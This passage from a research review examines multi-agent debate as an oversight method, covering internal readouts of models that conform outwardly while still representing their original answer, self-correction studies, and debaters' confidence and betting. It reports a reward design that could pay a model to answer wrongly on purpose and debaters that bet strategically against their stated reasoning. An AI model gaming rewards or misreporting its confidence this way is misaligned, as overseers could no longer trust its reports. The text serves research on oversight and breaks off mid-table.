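3. Ni and Zou take the list from an earlier layer, at the point where the model is about to begin its second answer. They multiply it by a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how changes at that layer affect the last layer. They then apply the model's usual conversion.
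4. This ranks the whole vocabulary of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. If "Spain" is among the top 100, it counts as a hit.
5. They do the same for a control, the bridge of an unrelated question, and subtract its hit rate. A result of 0 means that Spain appears no more often than the control.

This method, called the Jacobian lens, computes the scores as W·norm(J·h), where h is the list, J is the matrix, and W is the model's own table for converting lists into scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. Ni and Zou chose the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data, and they used only questions that the model could answer on its own.

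The bridge might still be readable only because the model's earlier answer, Madrid, remained in the transcript. In a further test, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". The table gives the share of questions on which each model gave in and the bridge score in those cases.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
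|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the earlier answer visible, three of the four models still represented the bridge, Spain, while they answered Rome. The logit lens detected almost nothing in the same layers (0.06 at most). With the earlier answer hidden, all four represented the bridge, so they must have been able to work it out from the question.

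Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer had an even larger effect on whether it gave in at all. The model gave in only 8% of the time when it could see that answer, but nearly all of this resistance disappeared when the answer was hidden. This fits the jump in probability that Qian found once a debater had stated an answer. A debater that keeps its position may therefore be staying consistent with the transcript, and whether it sees its earlier answers depends on how the debate is designed.

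To test whether the leftover premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened it by adding the direction that corresponds to the bridge to the activations of models that had given in. At the best strength, this made the original answer the most likely next output in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They chose the strength after seeing the results, so this is only suggestive, but the Qwen models seem to have still been able to get from the premise to the original answer.

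### A premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou call these models "silent dissenters" but state that the dissent lies in a premise the model represents, and that representing a premise does not show that the model believes it. A person who reads "the country where the Sagrada Familia stands" will probably think of Spain, whatever they say next. A model could also represent Spain after being truly persuaded. If it had come to accept Rome as the capital of Spain, it would represent the same premise but give a different answer.

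We can conclude even less from a low bridge score. When a coordinator told the models what to answer regardless of their own view, they complied almost every time, and the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for the others. Nothing had persuaded the models, and they presumably just had no need to work out the answer. Llama's score of 0.03 is therefore not evidence that it changed its mind.

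The size of the effect also depends on the cut-off. When a hit must be in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score is 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three models. When ranks are compared without a cut-off, the bridge still ranks above the control in all four models, but the Jacobian lens outperforms the logit lens only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. The models are also fairly small and had to answer immediately, and their peers repeated one sentence word for word. Models that write out their reasoning first might behave differently.

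Ni and Zou tested whether such a readout could improve debate results by counting the debaters' internal answers instead of their stated ones, in unscripted debates among three copies of each model. After the first exchange, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common internal one in every model (76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). The internal count did better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated accuracy fell from 78% to 30% for reasons that Ni and Zou could not explain. Conformity was not the cause, since of the 648 debaters that had been right after the first exchange, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round and only 2 adopted a peer's.

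## Reviewing one's own answer without an opponent

A debater that changes its answer without copying a peer has presumably reviewed the answer and found something wrong. Researchers study this kind of review by having a model answer a question, critique its answer, and then answer again with the critique in its context. Some prompts combine the last two steps. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback, such as a test result or another model's opinion.

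### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Suppose a model has solved the gem puzzle like this:

1. Rubies: 175 − 35 = 140
2. Emeralds: 2 × 140 − 35 = 245
3. Total: 175 + 140 + 245 = 560

To correct itself, the model has to detect an error, locate it in step 2, and repair it by doubling 140 and recomputing the total. The repair is easy if someone points to step 2, because the model only has to reread the clause about emeralds. Detection is harder because the arithmetic in every line is correct. A model that recomputes each line will confirm 245 and 560 and accept the solution. Or it may flag an error in step 1 instead, change the count to 35 more rubies than diamonds, and make a correct line wrong.

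Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, measured these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and had people or a program mark the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. The human annotators had no special expertise but almost always agreed with each other.

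To test whether a model can correct a mistake once it has been located, Tyen and colleagues cut PaLM 2's solutions off just before the mistake and had the model write a different step and continue from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut at a random step. They conclude that finding mistakes is the main obstacle, though most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the mistake was located for the model.

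Models can struggle to locate an error even when they are given the correct answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports this for models that compare a student's wrong solution with a reference solution. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models their own failed reasoning and the correct answer, then asked each to write itself a hint without revealing the answer. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints helped less. Larger models may well do better, and a model might understand its mistake but still write a poor hint.

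### The 2023 finding

Several papers in 2023 claimed large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that two of the methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. The model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, and it got extra attempts at every question it missed. On a multiple-choice test, picking a new option at random after each wrong answer would also raise the score.

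GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the answer key determined whether it kept each answer. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers without the key, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. It answered only 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The wrong options there often look relevant, and a request to find problems may push the model towards one of them. Other wordings of the request sometimes made the drop smaller, but none improved accuracy.

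Huang and colleagues attributed a third method's gains on a writing task to a poor initial prompt. When they put the full instructions into that prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% and review lowered this to 75.1%. They concluded that models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The "Yet" in their title left room for improvement, and newer models do sometimes gain from review.

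### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods across models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. One method, Self-Refine, has the model repeatedly critique and rewrite its answer. On average, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K. Asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start did as well on GSM8K (92.0%) but worse on MATH (72.6%). Another method, Reflexion, lowered GSM8K accuracy to 67.6% when it ran without its usual external tools. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gained little from any method.

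The largest gain was on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. This gain is hard to interpret because the initial accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The first attempts probably had a problem other than weak reasoning, perhaps the format of the answers.

The benefit also depends on the type of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains on SAT, where a model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because the formula is a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", that the model can test one at a time. A failed condition reveals an error and shows which variables are involved. Multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, often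 allow no such check. The table gives changes as a share of all questions.

| Model | SAT, wrong to right | SAT, right to wrong | BBEH, wrong to right | BBEH, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
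| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how checkable each type of BBEH task was. Models gained more from review on the types rated more checkable (rank correlation 0.65).

Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained little partly because it had few errors left to correct on SAT. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had many left on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it started at 34.2%. Review corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a vote among several sampled answers, so some of the gains they report may come from the extra computation rather than from reviewing.

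### The same error in someone else's text

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whether the error is in its own text or the user's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes in either a model's own unfinished reply or the user's message. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when its own reply opened with the same claim.

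Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as 1 − p(own)/p(user), where each p is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error planted in its own reply or in the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

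Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models did have the ability to correct these errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because typical fine-tuning examples almost never show a writer catching their own mistake. Transcripts from reasoning models contain many such corrections.

These models were continuing a reply and had not been asked to check it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, by contrast, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning notes and told it to audit its reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry from a memory store. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly, by 23 to 93 percentage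 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on maths rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. The label mattered more than the repetition, since repeating the claim inside the notes barely helped.

But explicitly rejecting a claim did not lead to better answers. The models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one, and the labels did not significantly change final accuracy. The experiment was small, with about 30 tasks per combination, and it used only tasks where the model had not corrected the claim unprompted. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the claim every time under every label.

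Planted errors probably exaggerate the effect too. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A planted error is often one the model would not have made itself, whereas a real one may come from a gap in its knowledge or a misreading that it would repeat whoever wrote the text.

### Training a model to correct itself

Fine-tuning on examples of corrections is an obvious remedy if ordinary training data rarely contains them. It reduced the blind spot Tsui found for planted errors by 76%. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had much less success when they tried it on a model's real errors. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each MATH problem twice. Between attempts, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it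 found.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus examples with both attempts right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
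| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When every training example ended in a corrected answer, the model kept changing right answers as well as wrong ones. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right made it much less likely to change any answer. After one version of this training, it didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

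Kumar and colleagues identify two problems with fine-tuning:

- **Distribution shift.** The examples show corrections of the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. During training, it got better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones.
- **Behaviour collapse.** The model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with few or no edits.

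Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh attempts solves the first problem but not the second. If a model can earn full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, the training does not specifically reward learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt and penalises first attempts that drift from what the original model would have written, so the model can earn more reward only by improving on its first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is therefore α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero when both attempts are right or both are wrong.

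If α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total (1 + α) than two right answers (2), so a model could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. This does not seem to have been a serious problem, since first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points between the two attempts. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, since the share of problems that the model corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The model seems to have become better at telling which answers needed changing. If it had only become more reluctant to change its answers, as the fine-tuned models did, it would have made fewer corrections too.

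SCoRe needs an answer key during training, though not afterwards, so it suits maths and code better than the hard-to-check questions that oversight debate is meant for. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also learned to correct themselves by training on problems with known answers, which may be why a separate review of their answers adds little.

### What an opponent could add

An opponent might point out errors that a model misses when it reviews its own answer. In the gem puzzle, it could point out that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the model would only have to correct its answer. The opponent should also be more likely to object to the mistake than the model that wrote it, because it reads the mistake as someone else's text.

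The argument assumes that the opponent does not make the same mistake, but a copy of the same model often will. Tsui showed models their own real errors in a user's message, which put them in roughly the position of a copy acting as the opponent, and they missed about nine in ten of the errors. Copies sometimes disagree by chance, but voting can make use of that without debate. With nine responses from GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues got 88.2% accuracy by voting and 83.0% by peer debate. A different model, or a copy with different information, should be a more useful opponent.

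The model must also be able to tell good criticism from bad. Tyen and colleagues used a repair procedure that does not make this distinction and rewrites whichever step the critic identifies. When that step was chosen at random, the procedure made 7% to 16% of the correct answers wrong. In a simulation, the procedure corrected more answers than it made wrong on most tasks once the critic identified the right step about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 identified the right step less often than that.

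A model with good judgement could benefit from a less reliable critic. Chen and colleagues report partly encouraging evidence. On problems they had already solved, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B adopted false claims from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, while Qwen adopted such claims 83% of the time when they appeared in its own notes. But when the prompt told Qwen to treat an outside memory store as true and not verify it, the rate for claims from the store rose to 70%. The claims also came without supporting arguments, and Hao and colleagues found that plausible false arguments were much harder for GPT-4o to resist.

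### Debating whether to trust a passage

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, combine self-review with an opponent that has different information. They ask what a model should do when a passage contradicts what it remembers. In one example, the passage dates a census of an Iranian village to 1966, but the right answer is 2006. Their method, Self-Reflective Debate for Contextual Reliability (SR-DCR), works as follows:

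1. The model answers the question without the passage. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the words of that answer or, for models that do not reveal probabilities, how often it gives the same answer in 16 further samples.
2. A defender reads the passage and argues for the answer in it. A critic, which has not read it, argues that the passage is misleading and supports the remembered answer.
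3. After six rounds, a judge decides whether the passage is reasonable.
4. If the judge accepts the passage, the system gives the passage's answer. If the judge rejects it and the model's confidence is at least 0.90, the system gives the remembered answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

The critic can be wrong, but its errors cannot come from the passage. On 600 questions, half of them with altered passages, SR-DCR had the highest overall accuracy with four of the five models. GPT-4o scored 74.6% with SR-DCR, compared with 70.8% in ordinary peer debate. The exception was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored higher in peer debate (72.7%) than with SR-DCR (69.8%).

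These gains may be overstated, because several of SR-DCR's scores do not fit the 60 questions asked at each size of alteration. One score is 47.46%, which is 28 out of 59. The scores may leave out some questions that the system declined to answer, which would make SR-DCR look more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also compared it with a simpler judged debate between the passage's answer and the remembered one. That debate had neither the uninformed critic nor the confidence check, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped.

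In the simpler debate, more argument made the judge more likely to believe a passage, whether or not it was true. When GPT-4o debated for five rounds instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.0% on true passages but fell from 57.3% to 45.3% on altered ones. The drop was largest for the subtlest alterations, from 56.7% to 33.3%.

A critic that has not read the passage also has little information to use when the model does not know the answer. With ordinary prompting, the model followed altered passages more than 70% of the time on questions it knew poorly, even when the alteration was blatant. SR-DCR can decline to answer such questions, but only if the judge has first rejected the passage.

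## Judging one's own standing during a debate

An argument can make a debater more or less confident without changing its answer. In a debate with assigned sides, that confidence may be about whether its side is right or whether it will win.

Suppose the experimenters assign a debater the answer 560 in the gem puzzle, and the judge cannot work out the whole sum. The debater can reasonably be 98% sure that the answer is 595 and still give itself a 40% chance of winning, because the judge might not notice the extra subtraction.

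*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models' ratings as debaters depended heavily on whether they were arguing for a view they already held, but ability also mattered. When each pair of models argued both sides, OpenAI's o3 had an estimated chance of more than 60% of beating any other model in the test, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A strong debater may therefore have good reason to expect to win even when arguing for a side it thinks is false.

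### What coherent confidence requires

Whichever kind of confidence we mean, a coherent debater's confidence before hearing an argument should equal the average confidence it expects to have afterwards.

For example, suppose a debater gives itself a 60% chance of winning and is waiting for its opponent's reply. It estimates that opponents reply strongly in 30% of the debates it wins and 80% of those it loses. The overall chance of a strong reply is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. By Bayes's rule, a strong reply should lower its confidence to 0.18 / 0.5 = 36%, and a weak one should raise it to 0.42 / 0.5 = 84%. Strong and weak replies are equally likely, so its expected confidence after the reply is the average of 36% and 84%, which is still 60%.

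If the debater expected to be at 70% on average after the reply, it would have reason to say 70% now. The condition allows large changes in a single debate but not changes that the debater could have predicted. In symbols, E[b_after | b_before = p] = p. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, a term that also appears in a theorem about average correctness in peer debate.

A debater's confidence estimates can be coherent without being calibrated. If its estimated chance of winning stays at 70% throughout every debate but it wins only half of them, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

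In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned the condition into a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They fit the line Δb = β₁b + β₀, where b is a model's initial belief in a claim and Δb is how much that belief changes. Their score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. With a score of 0.1, the change in belief is on average 6 percentage points higher for a model that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%.

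Zhonghao He and colleagues tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change, which it should not do if the model updates rationally. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves about future events, opinions posted on Reddit and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model estimated their beliefs from what they wrote. The researchers found predictable changes across models, subjects and ways of reasoning, and models whose changes were more predictable made less accurate forecasts.

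The slope does not capture every violation. If all debaters became 10 points more confident regardless of their initial confidence, β₁ would be zero and the whole drift would appear in β₀. Detecting a uniform rise like this requires checking average confidence.

### Ten models bet on themselves

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured language models' confidence that they would win a debate. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated six policy motions, one of which would require G20 countries to join a single carbon market. Each debater wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private note.

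The experiment included 60 debates in each of four setups. In three of the setups, each model debated an identical copy of itself and was told so. The table gives the average bets.

| Setup | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
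| Identical copies, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Not every model became more confident. In debates between different models, Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 65.4% to 64.0%. When the prompt said that the odds were even, about half of the average rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had started at 36.3% and 43.3%. Part of their rise was therefore a correction towards 50%, although Qwen-Max overshot to 61.7%. In the same setup, o3-mini and QwQ-32B started and finished at about 50%.

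It is unclear how reliably a reminder of the odds keeps opening bets near 50%. Prasad and Nguyen write in their main text that debaters in the fourth setup had to infer the even odds, but the prompt in their appendix states the 50% chance. If the appendix is right, the same reminder did not work in that setup, where bets were public.

People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite Meer and Van Wesep (2007), who found that US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models' did.

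### What the bets show

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both debaters to be more than 75% confident of winning. This would be true if both had the same information, but each debater placed its bet after writing its own latest speech and before seeing the opponent's.

Suppose each final speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and two equal speeches leave the result to chance. A debater that has just written a strong speech will beat a weak one and has an even chance against another strong one, so it should bet 75%. If both speeches are strong, both debaters should bet 75%, and neither has made a mistake. If both are weak, both should bet 25%.

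Average bets of 72.9% and 83.3% are overconfident, whoever won the debates. Each debate has one winner, so the two debaters' chances of winning must average 50% across all debates, whatever information each debater has. This is true even when one model is stronger, because its advantage is the other's disadvantage.

The rise during the debate is also hard to justify. The debaters opened at 72.9%, which overestimated their chances, so on average their opponents' speeches should have been better than they expected and lowered their bets. A rise would have been more reasonable if they had underestimated themselves at the start. Strictly, though, the coherence condition concerns the debaters' own expectations, and Prasad and Nguyen did not ask them to predict their later bets.

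We also can't tell whether the more confident debaters were more likely to win. Six model judges decided the debates between different models, but they were unanimous in only 38.3% of them. They also gave 71.7% of the victories to the side opposing the motion, which Prasad and Nguyen could not explain. If that bias also applied to debates between copies of the same model, a debater told that it had exactly a 50% chance might have had about 30% or 70%, depending on its side, though the average over both sides would still be 50%.

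### Whether the bets were sincere

A debater's bet may differ from the probability it would give if asked directly, because the rules Prasad and Nguyen describe give it no reason to bet its actual probability of winning. The winner received its own bet and its opponent's, while the loser forfeited its bet. If receiving its own bet just means getting the stake back, a larger bet brings no benefit and the best bet is zero. If it means winning that amount on top of the stake, a debater should bet 100 whenever its chance of winning is above 50%.

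A different rule could reward honest estimates by penalising the squared difference between the bet and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). If p is the chance of winning and b is the bet, both between 0 and 1, the expected penalty is p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b², which is smallest when b = p.

Some debaters bet strategically. One reasoned that its copy would also bet high, so it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". Another wrote that the debate was very close but that it would bet above 50 to show its confidence.

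Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the models' bets with their private notes. In private debates between identical copies, it judged 11.6% of bets too high for the reasoning in the note and 2.3% too low. Among notes that gave a probability, 17.6% did not match the bet, rising to 20.4% when bets were public. But in debates between different models, where confidence was highest, 94.4% of bets matched the notes. Deliberate overbetting therefore can't explain much of the overconfidence in those debates, unless the models were also insincere in their notes.

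### Asking for the other side's case

Debaters' confidence rose less during a debate when they were prompted to consider how they might lose. Prasad and Nguyen told models debating identical copies of themselves to think through why they would win and also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". Average confidence rose by 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11.1 points under the standard prompt. The rise was 5.7 points with a prompt that had debaters reason from other perspectives, and 6.7 points when they were falsely told that the opponent was a highly skilled debater.

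None of these prompts made the debaters well calibrated. With the most effective one, they started out more confident than under the standard prompt, and their final confidence was 20 points too high. The prompt mainly made them more like the steady 70% debater described above, whose confidence is coherent but too high.

The speech instructions may have contributed to the rise. The rebuttal had to include a passage on "Why We Prevail", though it also had to list the debater's own weak points. The final speech had to explain why any lost points did not undermine the case. Debaters placed their bets right after writing these passages. This explanation fits the effect of the prompt that asked for the opponent's case, but Prasad and Nguyen did not test debaters without the speech templates.

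The experiments ran between February and May 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. If newer models behave the same way, this would be a problem for debate as an oversight method. In the 2018 debate game, an agent is supposed to resign when it no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and a debater that grows more confident whatever its opponent says will rarely resign. Protocols that require probability estimates from debaters would have a similar problem.

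### Confidence in the answer

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) measured a different kind of confidence, in debates between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B over 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first and stated its confidence, then the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, each could then defend or change its answer.

In one debate, DeepSeek and Qwen discussed whether talent affects how hard students work. Talent and effort had a correlation of −0.66 among students at elite institutions, and DeepSeek answered yes. Qwen replied that talent and effort each help a student get in, so admitted students with less of one tend to have more of the other, even if neither affects the other. DeepSeek accepted this and changed its answer to no.

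Models that defended their answers did not become less confident after criticism, and those that changed their answers often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one. This pattern can be coherent. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer is yes and thinks there is a 30% chance that the critic will persuade it, lowering its confidence in yes to 10%. For its average confidence in yes to stay at 70%, that confidence must rise to about 96% if the critic fails. The model will end up either 90% sure of no or about 96% sure of yes, so in both cases it will be more confident in its final answer than it was in its first.

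Some of the increase in confidence was also justified, since Qwen's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% over the debates and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%. However, the models were initially about as confident, in general, in wrong answers as in right ones. In 577 cases, the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the debate then corrected. A system that held debates only when the first speaker was unsure would have missed these errors.

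Vamosi and Forkert told the first speaker to be more self-confident, because in early trials the models had doubted themselves and taken much longer to answer. This instruction probably inflated the confidence scores. Models were also more likely to change their answers when the opponent was more confident, but it is unclear whether they were responding to the confidence score or to better arguments.

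### Holding on and overreacting

Kumaran and colleagues could separate a model's tendency to keep its own answer from its response to criticism. In their experiment on the latitudes of cities, they calculated Gemma 3 12B's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. The prompt gave the fictitious adviser's accuracy, so they could compare each change in confidence with the change Bayes's rule would give.

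Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of option A and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses B. By Bayes's rule, Gemma's confidence in A should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a shift that large would lower Gemma's confidence in A to about 37%, and it would switch to B. Advice that agreed with Gemma had nearly the right effect, at 1.1 times the Bayesian amount.

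Seeing its own first answer made Gemma overconfident. With no advice or other new information, it became 21 points more confident than it should have been. The effect depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, Gemma was no more likely to stick with it than when the answer was hidden.

In a simple task about even numbers, Gemma changed its own first answer only 8.8% of the time. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced that answer with a wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying the answer it was shown.

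The two biases partly cancel out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low when the prompt hid that choice and 9 points too high when the prompt showed it. GPT-4o showed both biases too. Reasonable confidence after criticism can therefore result from two offsetting errors, and changing what the debater sees could stop them from offsetting each other.

Debaters normally see their own earlier speeches, so the first bias may help explain why Prasad and Nguyen's debaters became more confident. But those debaters also read opposing speeches and showed no sign of overreacting to them. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Gemma received a letter and an accuracy rate rather than arguments, and it had no side to defend.

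### Confidence scores in peer debate

Stated confidence is often a poor guide to which peer debater is right. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's average stated confidence before any exchange was 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones. Initial confidence was also a poor predictor of which debaters would change their answers. Those that later adopted a peer's answer without seeing any reasoning had started at 96.7%, compared with 97.4% for those that never changed.

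*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports similar scores for models from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families, which rated their confidence at the maximum of 100 between 78.5% and 95.6% of the time. On a set of hard maths problems, Ministral's confidence averaged 98.1 after debate, but it was right only 14.4% of the time. Confidence was also less informative when models debated than when they corrected themselves alone. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when it corrected itself, but only 1.4 points when it debated.

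In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), by contrast, confidence became a slightly better indicator of correctness during debate. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54% of the time in the first round and 61% in the second, where 50% would be chance. But second-round confidence was still much more strongly correlated with first-round confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10). Answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers with 60–70% confidence.

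Training might improve how well debaters judge their own standing. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach debaters to state calibrated confidence and to consider each other's confidence. As with SCoRe, training a debater to judge whether its answer is true requires questions with known answers. Training it to estimate its chance of winning would be easier because every debate ends in a verdict. But a debater trained this way would learn to predict the judge's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

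## Giving way to wrong arguments and resisting right ones

When a peer objects to a debater's answer, the debater may give up a correct answer or keep a wrong one. Remedies for one of these errors often make the other worse.

Suppose several debaters each hear 100 objections to right answers and 100 objections to wrong ones. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Debater | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers kept |
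|---|---|---|
| Accepts every objection | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts objections that sound plausible | 60 | 10 |
| Accepts only objections that sound very strong | 20 | 50 |
| Rejects every objection | 0 | 100 |
| Checks each objection before deciding | 20 | 10 |

The debaters in the first four rows are progressively harder to persuade, so they abandon fewer right answers and keep more wrong ones. The debater in the last row has better judgement. It abandons as few right answers as the debater that demands very strong objections, and keeps as few wrong answers as the one that accepts plausible objections. A test that counted only abandoned right answers could not distinguish better judgement from stubbornness.

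How stubborn a debater should be depends on how often it is right. Suppose it starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and a peer objects to all 100. If it accepts plausible objections, it ends with 50 right answers (32 kept and 18 corrected). If it demands very strong objections, it ends with 74, and if it rejects every objection, it stays at 80. It improves only if it checks the objections, which brings it to 82. A strong debater among weak peers therefore needs very good judgement before listening to them improves its answers.

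### Strong debaters among weak ones

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, groups of three debaters answered 100 questions from each of three tests, exchanged solutions for two rounds and then voted. The debaters were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, models from 2023–24 with very unequal abilities. Working alone, they scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% respectively on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows how accurate the groups' votes were before and after debate, averaged over five repetitions.

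| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
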